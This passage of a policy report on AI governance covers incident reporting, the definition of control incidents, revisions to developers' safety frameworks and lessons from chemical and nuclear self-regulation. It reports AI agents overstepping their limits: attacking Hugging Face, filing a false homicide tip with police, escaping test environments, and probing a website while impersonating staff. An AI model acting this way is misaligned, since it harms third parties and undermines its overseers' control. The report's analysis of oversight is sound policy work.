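In the cases where the intervals can be separated, most of the delay came before detection. A legal deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident would have shortened these delays very little. It could even make things worse by giving companies a reason not to look for incidents. A rule on deadlines therefore needs to be paired with a requirement to monitor for incidents, or at least to keep records that can be searched later.

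OpenAI reported most quickly when the victim of its agents' attack, Hugging Face, had already gone public. That may be a coincidence, but a developer has less to gain from silence once outsiders are investigating. Even then, Hugging Face waited several days to learn whose agents had attacked it. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer and rules on which data developers must preserve.

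These delays cannot show a trend, because outsiders know only of the incidents that somebody found and disclosed. A more thorough search can make the record look worse. Anthropic found most of its lesser incidents by extending a review of test records that it began in July, according to a passage PJ Media quotes. If the company finds incidents from 2024, its average time to detection will rise because it looked harder. It would be fairer to group incidents by the month they happened and count how many the developer caught within, say, 30 days.

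### What Washington asked for in October 2026

On October 9, the day Anthropic published its report, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent repeats. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its statement said. PJ Media, which is generally friendly to the administration, noted that the statement included no penalty for failing to report. A few days later, the force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process, as Hoefer recounts.

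"Immediately" is also hard to apply without a starting point. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests deadlines that depend on severity, from 24 hours for the worst incidents to 15 days for the mildest. Under those deadlines, Anthropic's nine days would have been acceptable for a tip that went to a spam folder, but far too slow for an attack on a hospital.

NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the detailed guidance on October 16. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. These include limiting an agent's access to what its task requires, agreeing on severity scores before an incident, rehearsing the response, and opening a channel for outsiders to report incidents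 to the developer.

The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and those actions compromise the explicit or implicit limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. The incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. If an attacker tricks the agent with hidden instructions, the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, so they are not primarily a control incident. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident, so an agent that breaks into another company's network is involved in both.

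A "control near-miss" is an event that could have led to this kind of incident but in which no limit was breached. A breach counts as an incident even if it causes no harm, as when an agent escapes its test environment but does no damage. If engineers discover before a test that they left the environment connected to the internet, that is a near-miss.

The Philadelphia tip is a harder case because, read narrowly, Anthropic's instructions didn't prohibit it. According to ABC News, Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The definition also covers implicit limits, however, and not lying to murder investigators is surely one. Including implicit limits makes the definition more useful, though it also lets a company argue that an embarrassing event doesn't qualify.

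According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should meet any applicable legal duties, voluntarily share details of control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA, and, where appropriate, inform the public as early as feasible. Parnes (2026) objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims exposed. One of the ten practices, coordinating with affected parties, partly answers this objection, but victims cannot enforce a voluntary practice.

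The guidance does cover systems that other proposals would miss. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) treats frontier AI as a "security-critical" sector, like aviation and nuclear power, and proposes mandatory reporting once a model is in use. That rule would miss the Hugging Face attack, the Philadelphia tip and the visa applications, which all happened during testing. GovAI also wants reporting rules to cover training, evaluation and a developer's internal use.

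The government has not settled what it will do with the reports. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin dated November 2, still lists the sharing of incident information as an area for future work, although the need for it was explained at NIST's workshop in May, which more than 400 people attended. Slides from that event, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish formal notification of a government body from the continuing exchange of lessons among developers, researchers and governments. The US government now has a basic form of notification but has hardly started on the exchange of lessons.

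### Candour against liability

A good incident report records what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers already knew and which safeguards fell short. As Hoefer observes, a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor could use the same information to prove what the company knew and when.

This risk is now real. ABC News reports that a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and that OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". In Pennsylvania, a person generally commits a misdemeanour by knowingly giving the police a false report, according to CNA's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* (2026). Nobody at Anthropic seems to have known about the Philadelphia tip when the model sent it, so a prosecution looks unlikely. But if engineers in another case had seen such tips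 before and let the tests continue, their own account would be the best evidence against them.

A safe harbour is a legal promise that conduct such as candid reporting will not be used against the person who reports. GovAI recommends a pilot to encourage early and candid reports. The effect on a developer's incentives is easiest to see with invented figures. Suppose a failure would cost a developer $10 million in penalties if the regulator learned of it, and outsiders have a one-in-five chance of discovering it. Reporting costs $10 million, while silence has an expected cost of $2 million. A lawmaker can make reporting the cheaper choice in either of two ways:

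- Reduce the penalty for a reported failure to less than $2 million.
- Raise the penalty for a concealed failure above $50 million, so that silence has an expected cost of more than $10 million.

The second way offers no leniency, which makes it attractive when an incident has victims, but it does not work for near-misses. If outsiders have no chance of discovering an event, no penalty for silence will deter it, and even a small penalty for reporting is enough to discourage reports. So people who report near-misses need almost complete protection. Protecting them also does little harm, because a near-miss injures nobody, so nobody loses a claim.

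For incidents that do hurt someone, regulators could adopt a limited safe harbour, drawing on aviation. The regulator would waive its penalty if the developer reported promptly and honestly, but victims would keep their right to compensation. The protection would cover the report, not the underlying facts, so a plaintiff who proved those facts from other evidence could still win. Deliberate breaches and concealment would not be protected. Without these limits, a developer could run careless tests and avoid the consequences each time by filing a report.

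The aviation bargain would be harder to copy for AI. It protects individual employees, many of whom fear for their careers, whereas an AI safe harbour would mostly protect companies that profit from the risks they take. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that some reporting systems allow anonymous or confidential reports. Anonymity can protect a pilot because there are many thousands of pilots, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a reader could often guess which one wrote an unsigned report. Developers would therefore have to rely mostly on confidentiality. Confidentiality already has some appeal, as Anthropic's October report left out the names of the outside organisations involved, at the request of some of them.

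The most serious difference may be who receives the reports. NASA receives pilots' reports because it is not the regulator. According to PJ Media, the Super Intelligence Force, which wants immediate disclosure from AI companies, includes consumer protection officials. A developer's lawyer would have good reason to review a candid report carefully before it went to them. NIST would be a more natural recipient, since it does not punish companies. Some developers, especially those with foreign customers, may hesitate to describe their weaknesses to the NSA because it is an intelligence agency.

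Opponents of a safe harbour can point out that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their 2026 incidents without one. They can also cite a smaller case from October, in which Trajectory Labs, an evaluation firm, gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, describes how both organisations published full accounts although nobody required them to. He compares the two organisations to the insurers who inspected ships and electrical appliances long before governments did.

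Neely concedes that two reports are a weak basis for an argument. He also thinks that each organisation behaved well because it was certain the other would publish. That pressure exists only when an outsider notices the incident. In the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July, neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached had noticed anything, and a near-miss involves no outside party. The voluntary record is therefore reassuring about incidents that outsiders notice, but it provides little information about other incidents.

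### Weakened, or never strong

Incident reporting was already limited in 2024, the earliest baseline. A British report that year warned that the UK government had no central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents, according to ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system*. It urged ministers to find out about new harms through proven reporting processes and "not through the news". Two years later, GovAI notes, the public still learned of the main incidents from companies, victims, independent researchers and government evaluators.

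*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) offers five checks for a national reporting system. By these checks, the US federal government started with very little in place and has progressed slowly.

| Check | Before July 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An official channel | General cybersecurity channels | A voluntary channel for AI control failures |
| A duty to report | General cybersecurity rules | The same, plus a White House demand with no stated penalty |
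| Near-misses included | No | Yes, voluntarily |
| Formal sharing of lessons | Only the developers' own agreement | Still mostly future work |
| Published official records of specific incidents | None known | Scattered statements, no known collection |

The legal reporting duties in California and the European Union also have gaps, but these gaps don't show that reporting has weakened. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but EU rules did not require an independent investigation or make developers share the lessons with one another, according to GovAI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has recommended an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents, but none exists.

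The developers' own information-sharing agreement is the best candidate for a real weakening. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share vulnerabilities, threats such as unauthorised access to their models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. If they shared such information in 2025 and have since stopped, the channel has weakened. If they never started, they broke a commitment. But the institute found the details of how the agreement is used unclear, so outsiders cannot tell whether either happened. The agreement's three categories also fit the 2026 incidents poorly. An agent that invents a police tip has not revealed a vulnerability in the usual sense, and nobody gained unauthorised access to the model.

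The record therefore shows that incident reporting was never strong. The claim that it has degraded fails the first step of the case for regulation, because there was no better period to decline from. The cases of the airlines in 2008 and the American evaluation centre are different. The centre had been publishing its assessments until officials told it to stop.

A government can still have good reason to create a reporting channel where none existed, as the United States did for aviation after the Dulles crash. But it has to justify the channel by what it would achieve, such as how many developers would have searched their own records sooner if they had heard about the Medicare intrusion in June. It cannot blame developers for the loss of a channel that never existed, unless they broke a specific promise. It should also compare a mandatory channel with the voluntary one that began in October,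 which is too new to call a failure.

The October guidance provides a baseline for later claims. If NIST published how many control incidents and near-misses it received each quarter, how long developers took to report them, and how many led to a warning that other companies could use, outsiders could eventually tell whether the channel was weakening. Without these counts, the channel could stop working without anyone outside the agencies noticing. A fall in near-miss reports could mean either that agents had become safer or that companies were reporting fewer of the near-misses they had.

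## Judging whether safety norms have weakened

Safety norms are harder to observe than evaluation bodies, which have budgets, or incident reporting channels, which have records. A norm exists mainly in what developers expect of one another, so outsiders have to infer how strong it is from what companies write and do.

### Why a norm holds among rivals

Rivals can keep a burdensome norm without an enforcer if each complies as long as it expects the others to. Social scientists call this conditional cooperation. A developer that spends a month on safety tests loses fewer customers if its competitors do the same, so it has some reason to comply until it stops believing that they will.

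Suppose five developers publish a full safety report with every release, but differ in how much they will put up with from the others.

| Developer | Keeps publishing while at least this many of the other four do |
|---|---|
| A | 4 |
| B | 3 |
| C | 2 |
| D | 1 |
| E | 0 |

While all five publish, each is willing to continue. Then D, in a hurry, stops publishing its reports. A now sees only three others publishing, so it stops too. That leaves B with two others, so B stops. C then stops because only E is left, and E continues to publish alone.

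If B had been willing to publish as long as two others did, it would have continued, C would have continued too, and three of the five would still be publishing. The same breach can nearly end a norm or only weaken it, depending on how many others must comply for one company to keep complying. Outsiders can't observe that number in advance.

A breach spreads this way only if rivals notice it and regard it as a breach. A developer that secretly skips a test may endanger the public, but it doesn't change anyone's expectations. If rivals accept a developer's reasons for changing its practice, they can keep their own practices unchanged.

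### Telling erosion from revision

Safety frameworks have to change, because a developer that still used its 2023 tests would mostly be testing for the dangers of chatbots. Four comparisons help distinguish a revision that corrects a rule from erosion that only loosens it.

1. **The old and new text.** Take one awkward situation, such as a model whose safeguards are not ready when a rival is about to release, and work out what the company had to do under each version.
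2. **The stated reason.** If a test failed to measure the danger, the rule was faulty and needed fixing. If the company complains that rivals don't follow the rule, the complaint may be fair, but it is also what one would hear when conditional cooperation is failing.
3. **The replacement.** A new rule should guard against the same danger, and outsiders should be able to check whether the company follows it.
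4. **Conduct afterwards.** A company may weaken its text and keep its practice, or do the reverse.

The timing of a change also matters. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its next security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, and it put the standard into effect the same month. Anthropic defended the change on its merits, saying that the dangers in question did not depend much on the few employees who might steal a model. But a company should expect suspicion when it relaxes a standard just before it has to meet it.

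### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless Anthropic's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic would pause training if a model became capable enough to need stricter security than the company had ready.

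A footnote allowed an exception under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, that this exception had broadened. In 2023 Anthropic had reserved it for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor heading for imminent global catastrophe.

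On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the general pledge. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it promises to delay development and deployment in two situations:

- Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
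- Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk. Anthropic will delay until its own protections are as good.

Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, where Anthropic commits only to "strongly consider" a pause. Anthropic also controls the definition of a highly capable model, which triggers its commitments, and it revised that definition twice between February and July. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation.

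Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests no longer gave clear results. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could not argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Second, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety. Third, Anthropic could not build some of the later safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND considers its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible".

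The new policy also describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet, but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for. In terms of the five developers, Anthropic withdrew its promise because it expected others to defect, before it had seen them do so.

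In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year, describes it mainly as a correction of design flaws. The company's leaders thought its models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect the models from state-backed thieves by then without a pause, perhaps of years, or something equally drastic. A rule with such drastic consequences also put pressure on the people who had to judge whether a model had crossed a threshold.

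That pressure is a real fault in the rule. According to Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, and neither is a fault in the rule. Both accounts can be true, but the second better fits an erosion of safety norms.

In the comments under Karnofsky's post, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In his view, a company has not committed to pausing if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes. Another said the change broke a promise on which people had based career decisions. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. His post accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

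The demand for specifics is fair, because a broken promise mainly wrongs the people who relied on it, such as someone who joined Anthropic because of the pledge.

Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic believes it isn't viable for any developer to be careful alone, it should campaign harder for regulation. They acknowledge that the company has taken some steps and that the political climate is difficult.

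The pledge's replacement is mostly disclosure. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, which also covers some models it uses only internally, and must explain why it decided to go ahead. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the policy, must both approve. A separate roadmap lists nonbinding safety goals, and the company grades its own progress on them. An outside review is required only when a model is highly capable and the risk report is heavily redacted, although since April the trust can also demand one.

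Williams and Freund's initially poor opinion of the rewrite improved. They note that no other frontier developer explains such decisions in a structured way, and they prefer an honest admission to a promise that the company would not have kept. But a company can tell the public in a risk report that a model is dangerous and still sell it, which a pause would prevent.

Anthropic's conduct since February has been better than its written policy. It kept its existing safeguards. Its July revision limited the fully unredacted reports to a group of at least 200 employees, which was a small step back, but it also required the company to disclose where it had cut the public version. Because the pledge to stop has weakened while the reporting around it has improved, neither "betrayal" nor "routine update" describes the whole rewrite.

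### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI had made a narrower change ten months earlier. In April 2025 it added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

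The clause weakens OpenAI's framework in one situation, because of what rivals might do. The public announcement is a useful replacement because it would let outsiders know when OpenAI had used the exception. So far the clause only permits OpenAI to weaken the norm, and the company is not known to have done so. When GPT-6 Astra reached the framework's "Critical" threshold in 2026, OpenAI strengthened its protections.

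OpenAI's exception applies after a rival has released something dangerous, whereas Anthropic no longer waits for such a release. A clause that depends on a rival's act may help maintain a norm, since each developer knows that its own carelessness would free the others from it. Such a clause can also fail if developers disagree about whose safeguards are "comparable", because each may then believe the other broke the norm first.

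### What the compliance studies measured

Changes in wording matter less if companies were ignoring the old wording. The most careful count of compliance is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It splits the eight commitments that companies made to the White House from 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 signatories on what each had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

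The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed as much as a year later than the others. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies 41%. The members may have scored higher because companies behave better when they can watch each other. But they are also the developers whose business the commitments fit best, so membership may have had little effect on their scores.

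A company may have kept a commitment and still scored low on it, because the companies had promised to publish reports on their models but not proof that they kept their other commitments. The problem is worst for the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Eleven companies scored zero there, and some may not want to publish details of their defences that could help thieves. The study gives the average score on this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure fits the scores it reports for individual companies. Other scores are too high, since companies that make no images or audio mostly got full marks on the commitment to watermark them.

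In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 companies with a published framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that the other eight signatories, including all three Chinese companies that signed, broke the promise.

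The Midas Project (2025) was harsher, finding that most of the original 16 had failed at least one part of the promise. It named Meta and xAI among them, although METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists published documents from both, with xAI's as a draft. METR's list records whether a document exists, while the Midas Project also assessed its contents.

The Seoul signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Anthropic's new policy is hard to reconcile with that promise. The company could correctly answer that signatories set their own thresholds, but a threshold that moves whenever a rival is careless gives the public very little protection. The Seoul promise is a better basis for accusing Anthropic of breaking a commitment than anything employees said in conversation, because the company made it to governments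 and in writing.

Measured by the number of published frameworks, the norm has grown stronger, from one company in September 2023 to twelve in 2025, and some laws now require publication. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, gave the twelve low scores on 65 weighted criteria, which draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The commitments were often so vague that outsiders could not predict what a company would do or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this may be natural in such a young field.

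Outside checks on compliance could help. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 have both committed to commissioning them. Anthropic kept that commitment in its rewrite. In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups complained to the leaders of the US Senate that neither lawmakers nor the public can see whether companies keep their own safety commitments. The letter, which ARI (2026) published, asks for binding standards, so it is not a neutral source, but the academic studies support this claim.

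These studies are snapshots, so a norm that scored 53% could have been strengthening or weakening. Two repeated indices come closer to measuring a trend, and in 2025 they moved in opposite directions. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in December 2025, though part of the fall probably comes from changes to the indicators and the addition of companies such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, experts' grades for companies rose slightly between July and December 2025. OpenAI went from C to C+ and Google DeepMind from C− to C, while Anthropic stayed at C+.

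Late reports are easier to judge because releases have dates. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available, calling the release experimental, about three weeks before it published a model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report of its own and argued that it was not a frontier model. In July xAI released Grok 4 about six weeks before publishing its model card. Google's and OpenAI's excuses are not absurd, but a norm that exempts experimental models protects few people if many are already using one.

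### The pauses of 2026

The best evidence against a general decline is that developers stopped work in 2026 when nobody could compel them to. In August OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios, and OpenAI said it held back its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic wrote at the end of that month that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced a much broader pause that covered training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Associated Press. Days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority in internal tests.

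These decisions cost money, and OpenAI made them without any assurance that its rivals would wait. They are evidence against the view that competition makes it impossible for one company to stop. They are also consistent with Anthropic's clarification in April that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, whatever its policy required.

But the summer's pauses followed break-ins by the companies' own models, when carrying on had become risky for the companies themselves. The old pledge was supposed to work before anything had gone wrong. The pauses whose length is known were also short. Two weeks of lost training is weak evidence of whether a company would accept the years-long pause that Karnofsky thought the old policy might require. The shelved release is better evidence for the norm, because OpenAI acted on a test result before the public could use the model.

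### The White House accord

Six companies accepted a common set of duties in the White House accord of September 29, 2026. Larger groups had also made joint commitments in 2023 and at Seoul. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agreed to set up four layers of control: monitoring of its models during training and use, an internal team to check that monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to review the audits and enforce repairs.

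The accord has no formal means of enforcement. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding" and that some commentators have questioned how strict and clear its controls are. The controls do not appear to apply to the rest of the industry. Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed the 2023 commitments, are not among the six signatories.

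The companies had no public deadlines for two months. Administration officials met with them on December 3 and announced deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Date | What the signatories are to have done |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Formed an internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a process for internal controls |
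| January 31, 2027 | Put minimum internal standards in place and, as an aim, held a meeting of the board committee |

Shared deadlines suit conditional cooperation, because each company can see whether the others have done their part. But the duties are procedural, and the announced milestones include no rule about when to stop, so a signatory could meet every deadline and still release a model that its auditor considered dangerous. In early December none of the deadlines had passed, so the accord was evidence of what the companies were willing to sign, but not yet of whether they would comply.

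### Whether breaches spread or only coincided

If breaches spread between developers, we would expect a developer to loosen its rules after a rival did and to cite the rival's conduct as a reason. The order of events suggests this may have happened. Anthropic broadened its exception in October 2024, OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, and Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026. All three changes refer to what competitors might do, but only to competitors in general, and a shared origin explains Anthropic's exception and OpenAI's clause at least as well. Before either company had broken a commitment, both had the same template in METR's original proposal for such policies, which Karnofsky helped to develop in 2023. It already recommended letting a developer continue if its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous.

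The overdue reports of 2025 also look like coincidence. Three companies were rushing to release models in the same few months, and Google and OpenAI each had an excuse that did not depend on what the other had done. Competition probably pushed all three in the same direction, rather than one breach causing the next.

There is clearer evidence that good conduct spreads. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one. In September 2026, OpenAI also matched Anthropic's pledge to embed evaluators. If companies copy one another's commitments, they may well also copy decisions to weaken them. Williams and Freund worry that other developers will use the 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding any disclosure. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should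 make a commitment that Anthropic cannot.

There is no good evidence so far that another developer has weakened its framework because Anthropic did. A pressure that all developers face explains the changes better. This matters for assigning blame, because making one company restore its old pledge would not change the pressure on it or on the others. The accord may soon provide a clearer test. If one signatory openly misses the December deadline, and others then miss the January one and give the first company's lapse as their reason, outsiders will have seen one breach lead to others.

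## Whether developers can repair the institutions themselves

The loosening of safety frameworks seems to come from a pressure every developer faces, so one company can do little about it alone, but developers might do better together. Other industries have tried to regulate themselves after a disaster, and researchers have studied how well it worked.

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three ways self-regulation can go wrong. The worst companies may join to hide among better ones (adverse selection). Members may sign a code and then do little to follow it (moral hazard). Other companies may stay out and free-ride on the industry's better reputation.

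### The chemical industry after Bhopal

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the whole chemical industry, because Americans who did not live near a chemical plant did not distinguish between companies. By 1990 only 14% of the public had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30% ten years earlier. Nash, who has studied industry codes, finds that trade associations impose environmental codes on their members only when people consider the industry unsafe or untrustworthy.

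The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, created such a code, called Responsible Care, in 1989 and required all its members, about 180 companies, to adopt it. It listed more than 100 management practices but did not require any particular results. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each member graded its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

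In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox found that companies in the programme improved no faster than other chemical companies. They used the emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what its size and branch of the industry would predict. The companies that joined tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than those that did not.

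King and Lenox also found signs that members improved more slowly than non-members, but this evidence is weak. The gap was about a ninth of the standard deviation in companies' yearly changes, and it lost statistical significance when they used a method that relies on companies joining or leaving during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier. Meanwhile, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. Non-members began improving faster after 1990 while members kept to their earlier pace, perhaps because outside attention shifted to companies that had not joined.

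Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of Responsible Care from differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't. They used factors that influence membership but should not otherwise affect a plant's emissions, such as whether its owner had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed. Across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, they estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. This is a large effect, given that plants in general were cutting their pollution by 4% a year. The estimate is wrong if early members of the association differed from other companies in other ways that affect pollution.

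The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a much better result for accidents in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* They counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital, and estimate that Responsible Care cut the yearly chance of such an accident at a member's plant by 69%, from 4.31% to 1.32%. Before any adjustment, members' plants had more accidents than other plants (1.59% a year against 1.12%), so the finding depends heavily on how well the model adjusts for more dangerous companies being more likely to join. The estimated reduction is also significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance would produce an effect this large up to one time in ten if the programme did nothing. They found no significant fall in fatal accidents alone.

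Their explanation for the difference between accidents and pollution is plausible. An accident costs a company money in lawsuits and insurance, and closer attention from managers is a fairly cheap way to prevent one. Cutting emissions takes expensive equipment and often brings no profit. If Responsible Care worked, it seems to have done so where members already had their own reasons to want the result.

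From 2005 the programme required members to have an outsider certify their compliance, which should have reduced moral hazard. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years, though serious accidents are rare, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected.

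The trade body, since renamed the American Chemistry Council, gives a more positive account. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6% reduction in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017 and outside audits at nearly 1,200 facilities. Without a comparison with non-members, these figures can't show that the programme caused the reduction.

### The nuclear operators' institute

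In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) recounts that President Carter's panel recommended an industry safety body, and that nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO sends experienced plant operators to inspect every American nuclear plant and keeps its assessments of individual plants confidential.

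INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but Devanney, a blogger who thinks far more highly of INPO than of the government's inspectors, argues that a plant that didn't belong would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He also points to the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law that requires the other operators to contribute if an accident costs more than one plant's own insurance covers, so each has money at stake in how the rest behave.

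INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant. By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) draws on well over 100 interviews and credits INPO with transforming the industry's safety. Interviews can show how INPO puts pressure on a badly run plant, but not how many accidents it has prevented. Practically every plant belonged to INPO, so there was no group of non-members to compare them with. Three Mile Island also changed what the NRC demanded and what the operators feared, and either change could have improved safety without INPO.

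Even people who wanted a body like INPO saw it as an addition to regulation. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a White House commission considered one for offshore drilling. It might have passed its evaluations of drilling projects to insurers and government regulators, according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). Bill Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, said any new body would come on top of strong federal regulation.

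### Changing who pays the auditor

An outside check may achieve little if the inspector depends on the company for work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution.

The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put 233 plants, chosen at random, under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

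- Each plant received an auditor at random instead of choosing one.
- The auditor earned a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent agencies repeated a random 20% of the audits.
- In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accuracy.

*Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that almost 75% of audits under the old system put a plant's emissions of particulates (fine airborne particles) just below the legal limit, compared with 19% under the new one. False reports of compliance fell by about 80% across several kinds of air and water pollution. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the researchers' own network, J-PAL, reports that the plants responded by cutting their emissions by 28%.

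This is much stronger evidence than the studies of Responsible Care or INPO, because the researchers chose at random which plants came under the new system. But they changed four things together, so their results don't show whether assigning auditors at random mattered more than, say, the repeat audits.

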